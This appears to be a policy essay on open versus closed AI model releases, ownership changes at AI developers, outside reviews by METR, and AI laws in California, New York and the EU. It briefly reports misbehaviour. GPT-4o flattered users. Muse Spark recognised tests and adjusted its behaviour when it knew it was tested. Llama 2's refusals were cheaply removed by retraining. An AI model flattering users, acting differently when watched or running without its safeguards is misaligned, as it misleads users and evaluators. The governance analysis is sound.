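Meta released Muse Glimmer with the essay and promised to open a version of Muse Spark. When it launched Muse Spark 1.3 a few weeks later, it would not say whether it would publish that model's weights too (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) explains the October release as a way to give everyone the freedom to run advanced models "wherever, including at home". But three days earlier, Meta had announced its stronger Muse Wonder models, which it kept closed. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged that Muse Wonder trailed only Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional tests. He thought Muse Spark Open was probably version 1.2 with extra safety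 training, which would make it two releases behind. Muse Spark Open also scored below China's best open models.

#### What changed at Meta

Meta's ownership cannot explain the change in policy. Zuckerberg, who owns about 13% of the company and controls 61% of the votes, was in charge both when Meta published its best model in 2024 and when it withheld its best model in 2026. Meta also did not have to satisfy an outside investor. PPC Land observed that Meta's essay on AI did not mention advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in one quarter and paid for the computing power the essay described.

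In 2024 Meta wasn't selling access to its models, which was one of the main reasons Zuckerberg had given for making them open. Over the next two years, Meta began to favor models that it could keep proprietary and charge for, according to Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*. That reason therefore no longer applied to Meta's best models. It still applied to older or smaller ones, which Meta could use to compete with Chinese companies for developers' loyalty. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, suggested that Meta also hoped releasing open models would win political support.

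Safety may also have contributed. A more capable model is more dangerous if misused, so a developer worried about misuse would also keep its strongest model closed and release a weaker one. Meta's actions in 2026 fit either motive. But the commercial explanation also fits Mistral, which opened its largest model because some of its customers will pay for control.

Ownership does affect how easily a developer can change its policy on releasing weights. Zuckerberg promised in August that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each model met them. This arrangement could stop an unsafe release, but it would not oblige Meta to publish anything. If Zuckerberg decided next year that Meta should stop releasing weights, no shareholder could outvote him.

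### The case for keeping a model closed

The developer of a closed model can correct a mistake for all users at once. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including harmful ideas. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later, without users having to do anything. If they had been running downloaded copies, OpenAI could not have made them install a corrected version.

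The developer of a closed model can also see how people use it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed worked for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the victims. The attackers had already broken into a few targets, so monitoring limited the harm but did not prevent it. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer would have had a record of what it did.

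Closed models can also have more layers of protection. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the model refuses to help with biological and chemical weapons because Meta filtered dangerous material out of the training data, trained the model to refuse, and added guardrails to the system around it. Someone who downloads a model's weights does not get that surrounding system. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for this reason and advised developers to add their own guardrails.

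A determined user can also remove an open model's safety training. In 2023 researchers at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous uses of AI, spent less than $200 retraining a version of Llama 2 so that it no longer refused harmful requests. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. That figure applies to the model as released, and a criminal with enough hardware could retrain it.

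The added danger of releasing a model depends on what people can already download. When Meta published Muse Spark Open, anyone who wanted a powerful model without supervision could already get a stronger one from China, so the release probably gave criminals little they lacked. This argument would not apply to releasing Muse Wonder or Claude Fable 5.2, because nothing as capable was available to download.

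Zuckerberg argued in his 2024 letter that wide access also helps defenders, since governments and large companies have more computing power than most criminals and can use the same models to stop them. Cybersecurity is a reasonable example, because a security team has to reproduce a flaw before it can repair it, and a cautious closed model may refuse to help. Mistral advertises that Large 4 does such work without unnecessary refusals. But equal access may still favor attackers, because defenders have to find and fix every serious flaw, while an attacker may need only one.

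### What users of a closed model depend on

The powers that let a developer protect its users also let it change or remove something they rely on. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the older model and others because they had become attached to it. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice, explaining that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

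OpenAI had a respectable reason to retire GPT-4o, the model in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the lawsuit over psychological dependency. The users who missed it most may have been the ones it was harming, and anyone who believes this will be glad that OpenAI could withdraw it. But OpenAI alone made the decision, and users could influence it only by complaining loudly enough, which worked in August but failed in February.

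Businesses can lose access to a closed model for reasons unrelated to safety. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with less than five days' notice. Windsurf made a popular coding assistant, and OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the company. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf's customers had to find another way to use Claude, although OpenAI never completed the purchase.

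#### Independent research

Researchers who use closed models also depend on the developer for access. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that it would shut off Codex, a model for writing code, in three days. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had relied on it. After complaints, OpenAI kept Codex available to researchers who applied for access, but they still needed the company's permission to check one another's work.

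Muse Spark shows what publishing weights can add. Before its launch, Meta let Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models, examine a nearly finished version. Apollo found that the model recognized that it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had observed, and sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being tested. Meta investigated and found early evidence that this awareness affected the model's behavior in a small number of tests, none of them related to dangerous capabilities, and decided to release the model. In April, outsiders could not check Meta's judgment for themselves. Since October, any laboratory with the hardware has been able to look inside a close relative of the model, suppress its awareness of tests and see whether it behaves worse. That version had different safety training, so the results might differ slightly.

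Laws and outside reviews can also require a developer to disclose how it decided to release a model, whether or not it publishes the weights.

### What released weights preserve

Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in 2026, which worried many developers who had built products on Llama, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Their products still worked, but they had no new Llama to move to, and the latest one, from April 2025, was soon far behind. Some could switch to another company's open model, but they would have to test and adapt their products again.

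An open model also protects people who never download it. Several companies, including Together AI and Fireworks, sell access to Muse Spark Open. A customer whose supplier raises its prices or goes out of business can switch to another and keep using the same model. Any company that sells access to a closed model needs the developer's permission.

Hardware is a more serious limit. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights. If each takes one byte, the model needs 816 gigabytes of memory, and Meta says it runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers with 1,024 gigabytes between them. At two bytes per weight, a common format for trained models, it would need 1,632 gigabytes, which is more than they have. Two such computers can serve a household or a small office, but a hospital network with thousands of staff would need its own data center or someone else's, and might end up renting from one of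 the cloud providers it had hoped to avoid.

Making a successor is harder still. A group that wanted to continue Large 4 without Mistral could retrain the existing weights for particular tasks fairly cheaply. To build a comparable model from scratch, it would need something like Mistral's 4,000 chips for two months, or about 5.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $23 million, not counting staff, failed experiments or training data. Developers seldom release that data. Muse Glimmer's users, for instance, can change the model but do not have everything used to make it. Meta trained it partly by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, in this case the closed Muse Spark.

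#### Licenses after a change of owner

The license can also leave users dependent on the developer. Lambert explains that a company earning more than $20 million a month across its whole business must get a separate license from Meta before it offers Muse Spark Open in a product. Suppose a maker of tax software earns $15 million a month and builds the model into its product, paying Meta nothing. If its revenue reaches $21 million a month, it has to negotiate with whoever runs Meta by then, and its customers already rely on the model. Meta's conditions also cover the model's outputs and any versions that others derive from it. Lambert expects many users to ignore the license and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations, but new management could be stricter.

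The Apache license on Mistral Large 3 carries much less of this risk, because the permission is irrevocable and doesn't depend on a user's revenue. If an American cloud company bought Mistral, a French ministry that ran Large 3 on its own computers could keep using it indefinitely. With Large 4, the ministry would have to read Mistral's custom license closely, because the new owner would enforce it. Neither license would require the buyer to publish a Large 5. But the ministry would have time to look for another supplier, which a customer of a closed model might not get.

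## Rules and outside checks that bind a closed developer whoever owns it

A new owner can change a closed developer's prices, staff and release policy, and the people who rely on its models rarely have any say. Laws apply to the company whoever owns it, and an outside reviewer can make it harder for any owner to misstate what the company does. But regulators and reviewers can act only on what they know, and several leading developers have been disclosing less.

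### What developers disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI developers on their openness since 2023. Their latest index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), rates 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what went into a company's main model, such as data, labor and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses it and how the company reports misuse. The researchers asked each company to report on itself, but for six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, they had to collect the information themselves. They searched with the help of AI agents and checked each result by hand.

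| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. These figures exaggerate the recent decline because the researchers replaced the old indicators, made several of them harder to satisfy, and added new companies, two of which, xAI and Midjourney, scored only 14. But Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, and some companies stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. For example, AI21 Labs reported its model's computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

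Companies disclosed least about the data and computing power they used for training, how people use their models, and what effects the models have. Most companies published test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on the test questions may get a high score without being especially capable.

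IBM scored 95, so a commercial company can evidently disclose nearly everything on the list. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may demand such information, and it is not competing to build the most capable model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. Developers that publish their models' weights are not necessarily open about anything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged only 30.

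Outsiders know even less about what happens when people use the models. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five large companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. Companies have the conversation logs and incident reports that such research needs, but they also have a commercial reason not to study them too closely. If a new owner made a chatbot more flattering to keep people using it longer, outside researchers might notice the change in tone but would have no data on how it affected users. The paper recommends giving researchers structured access to data from deployed systems, probably with some legal protection for companies that provide it.

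None of the index's 100 indicators covers who owns a company or chooses its directors, so a developer's score could stay the same after a change of owner.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

An outsider with access to a company's internal records can check more than its public statements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several sections of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR then wrote an updated review, expecting Anthropic to revise the public report, so the criticism seems to have had some effect.

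Anthropic published its next report in August. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered the risk that Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. The argument from limited capability weakens as models become more capable. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

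The three reviewers only read Anthropic's internal version of the report and did no testing of their own. Even so, examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to redact or block their review, but did neither.

#### The research speed-up

On November 5, METR published two more assessments, based on much wider access. One examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. When models improve faster, a company has less time to test the safety of each one, so Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for such acceleration.

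In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers little indication of how close to two Anthropic thought the speedup might be.

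METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended stock market filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of its current models.

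Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR based its own estimate of the speed-up on an 11-week investigation by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Including other developers' models in the analysis lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

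#### Who decides what the public can read

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

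Anthropic said it wanted to keep competitors from using the information to move faster. The concern is reasonable because details of how a leading developer speeds up its research could help other companies do the same. But Anthropic benefits from a reassuring report, and it was also deciding which evidence others could check. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could read all of the evidence without publishing it.

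Anthropic also controlled what METR could examine. Midway through the investigation, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. That division is good evidence of a company's priorities, and a new owner could change it without announcing it. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

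A further arrangement gives METR more freedom. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) says that from October 15 six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

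Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any power it has. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its supervisors. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. METR took no payment for the November assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It also acknowledged that criticizing redactions might affect its future access to companies.

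METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic in public, which is evidence that it is not just a friendly reviewer. The bigger weakness is that the arrangement depends on Anthropic's current leaders, and a new owner with different views could end it. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not.

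### The laws in California, New York and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million, including that of their affiliates. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what safeguards they use, how they protect the model's weights, and how they use outside evaluators. The law addresses incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

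SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework but does not set a minimum standard of safety. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. It must also send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. It can remove trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions.

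Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Employees who work on such risks can report serious dangers or violations to the state attorney general, and their employer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

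New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As first passed, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature later agreed on amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the maximum penalty will be $3 million for violations after the first. The act has no whistleblower rules, so employees will have to rely on the state's general labor law.

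The RAISE Act also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. These developers must file a statement with the office naming their major owners, and update the statement when ownership changes. This is the only ownership disclosure duty in the three laws, and it does not let the office block a sale.

The EU's AI Act covers more models, because it presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must test such a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The developer must also publish a summary of the model's training data, one of the areas where companies scored worst on the transparency index. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce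 them a year later. Since then, the EU's general whistleblower law has also protected people who report breaches of the Act.

Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply with the law. The code requires signatories to give the AI Office a detailed safety framework and a risk report on each model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that has not signed must show compliance some other way.

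#### Whether federal law overrides the states

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Overriding one takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and proposals for such an act were still circulating in October 2026. Unless one passes or a court intervenes, SB 53 stays in force and the RAISE Act takes effect on schedule. Neither an act of Congress nor a US court ruling would change the EU's rules, which apply to American companies that offer their models in Europe.

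### When a buyer weakens the safety policy

Suppose Harbor, the invented developer, is large enough for all three laws to cover it. Its published policy promises that two outside groups will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before anyone uses it widely, even inside the company. On March 1, 2027, the cloud provider Northgate buys all of Harbor. On March 10, Northgate replaces the outside tests with a single review by Harbor's own staff.

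| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Harbor must disclose | The new policy and a justification, publicly, within 30 days | The same, and its new owner to the state office | If it signed the code, the new policy and the reasons for it, to the AI Office within five business days |
| What Northgate may change freely | How strict the policy is, as long as it covers the required topics | The same | Harbor's methods, but not its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks |
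| Who can act | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Harbor has until April 9 to publish the change in the two states, so it could release a new model on March 20, nearly three weeks before the public saw the weaker policy. The summary it must publish with the model would have to cover outside evaluators' involvement, so a careful reader might notice there was none. California's attorney general could not punish Harbor merely for choosing a weaker test.

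Harbor would break California's SB 53 if Northgate left the old policy on the website and skipped the outside tests. An employee on the safety team could report this to the attorney general. But a $1 million fine for one violation would hardly trouble Northgate if Harbor earned $10 billion a year, because Harbor would earn that much in less than an hour. Publicity or a series of violations might trouble it more. Harbor's customers could not sue under the law.

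The Commission has much stronger powers. It could demand documents, test the model itself, and order Harbor to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. The maximum fine would be $300 million. Northgate could defend the change if the internal review was just as good, and the Commission would need enough expertise to show that it was worse. European users might learn less than Californians, because the code requires companies to publish only a summary of their framework, and only where this is necessary to deal with systemic risks. The law applies mainly to models that a company puts on the EU market, so it might not cover one that Northgate kept for internal use.

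#### Changes that leave the legal policy alone

Northgate might not need to change the legally required document. Anthropic has a voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a separate "frontier compliance framework" for legal purposes. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI complained that the compliance framework was weaker and had no binding provisions on models used inside the company. He also criticized Anthropic for dropping the voluntary policy's earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility.

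Amodei's argument has some merit, because companies would probably promise less if every promise became legally binding. But if a company has two policies, a buyer could drop the more demanding one and still comply with the law. Anthropic also loosened its commitments without changing owners. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists further changes to its policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons.

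Northgate could also make an existing model more dangerous without training a new one. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe several ways to do this. A company can let a model work longer on each problem, connect it to better software tools, or give it restricted assets such as classified data. Suppose Harbor tested its model as a coding assistant, and Northgate then gave it a private collection of undisclosed software flaws. The weights would be the same, but the model might now be able to break into systems it could not have attacked before. Rules that require a report mainly when a company releases a new or substantially changed model could miss this.

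### Stronger options

#### Licensing the company

A licensing law would require a company to get the government's permission before training or releasing the most capable models. The regulator could make Harbor's outside tests a condition of its license, and Northgate would have to ask the regulator before dropping them. A regulator that could suspend the license would have much more influence than one that could fine Harbor $1 million.

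Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue for governing the organizations that supply models as well as the models. A license for the company could cover its security, its internal use of models and its response to incidents, which don't depend on any particular model release. They expect practical and legal difficulties, but think governments should start examining the idea before training matters even less to what models can do.

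A license's usefulness depends on how well the regulator judges what is safe, and a mistaken refusal could delay valuable medicines or security software. Compliance would cost a small developer proportionately more than Google, so licensing could strengthen the companies whose power worries its supporters. Licensing would also do little about foreign open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

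#### Mandatory audits

An early version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire independent auditors from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. Amodei says Anthropic had argued for a stronger law than the one that passed. A legal duty to be audited would solve the most obvious problem with METR's position, because no owner could cancel the audit. If the regulator chose the auditor and received the full report, the company would also no longer control who saw the evidence.

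Auditors need standards, however. Financial auditors check accounts against detailed rules that took decades to develop, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI has no settled method of measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report results from alignment tests, but they may have just trained their models to pass them. An auditor who certified such a company might give the public false confidence. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence first, so that researchers can debate it and develop standards. The redactions in METR's November assessment show how hard publishing it could be when the most useful evidence is also commercially valuable.

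An auditor could more easily verify whether Harbor had run the tests it promised, how much computing power it gave to safety work, and whether managers had overruled a warning, because these checks don't require a theory of how advanced AI might fail. Audits limited to such questions would still catch a buyer who kept a policy on paper but ignored it.

#### Approval of a new owner

A government could extend merger review beyond competition to consider whether the buyer will keep a developer's safety promises. Britain already requires advance approval for some purchases of AI companies on national security grounds, and the United States can block foreign buyers for similar reasons. With this wider power, a regulator could have made Northgate commit to Harbor's policy before the sale, when Northgate most wanted the regulator's cooperation.

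Officials could use the same power for other purposes. In July 2025, the US Federal Communications Commission approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, which owns the television network CBS, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias. A government that had to approve the sale of an AI developer could ask for changes to what the developer's chatbot told people about politics. The rule would have to cover hiring-and-licensing deals, or buyers would use them to avoid it. It would not restrain existing owners who changed their minds.

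#### A government special share

A golden share lets a government veto certain company decisions without holding a large stake. It remains in force when management changes, and the company's charter can list exactly which decisions it covers. For an AI developer, these might be a sale, a move abroad or the removal of a safety committee. Anthropic's founders already use a single share to hold a majority of the general vote, so the legal mechanism is familiar.

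The US government obtained a special share with veto rights in U.S. Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025. Within months, it reportedly used its influence to stop U.S. Steel from ending production work at a plant in Illinois. This suggests that a special share can be effective, but that an administration may care more about jobs than about the purpose that justified its veto. With an AI developer, an administration might be tempted to push for military use or to influence what the model says. A veto can also only block decisions, so it could not make an unwilling owner spend more on safety research.

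#### Public or nonprofit ownership

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that competition, profit and speed push developers away from safety, and that better rules alone will not change this. The researchers propose treating AI as a commons, a resource people manage for shared benefit, and prefer tools that people control to systems that act on their own. A government-owned developer would have no shareholders to demand an early release, and no one could buy it without the government's consent.

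Switzerland has tried this on a small scale. In September 2025, two of its federal universities and its national supercomputing center released Apertus, a language model with published weights, training data and code. Researchers can examine much more of it than of any leading closed model, but it was far less capable than the best commercial models. Few governments would spend as much on computing power for one laboratory as Anthropic or OpenAI spends.

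Nonprofit ownership may not last without a large and steady source of money, as OpenAI's history shows. A government could provide the money, but it might be as eager to beat other countries as companies are to beat their competitors, and it would be regulating itself. A public laboratory may therefore be more useful as a source of independent expertise for testing private companies' claims than as a replacement for those companies.

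### The bills before Congress

Several of these ideas were before the US Congress in late 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced models to join a Department of Energy testing program before release. Developers that refused could be fined at least $1 million a day, a far stronger incentive than California's $1 million per violation. Another bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees nationwide who report AI dangers or violations.

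The debate in October centered on the Frontier Act and a confidential draft Anthropic had circulated as an alternative. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the act in some ways and weaker in others. The Next Web reported that under the draft, outside evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic could argue that a judge would protect companies from arbitrary or political orders. Calvin thought the draft set an enormously high bar for government action. In Harbor's case, officials would have to prove that a disaster was close, but without outside testing they might not know whether one was.

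The draft would also have overridden significant parts of state law. A single national standard would be easier for developers to follow than a different law in every state. But Mowshowitz doubted that passing the draft was better than passing nothing, because it would remove state protections. Calvin thought its wording was meant to stop states from blocking dangerous models. Anthropic conceded that the language on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its new session begins in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.
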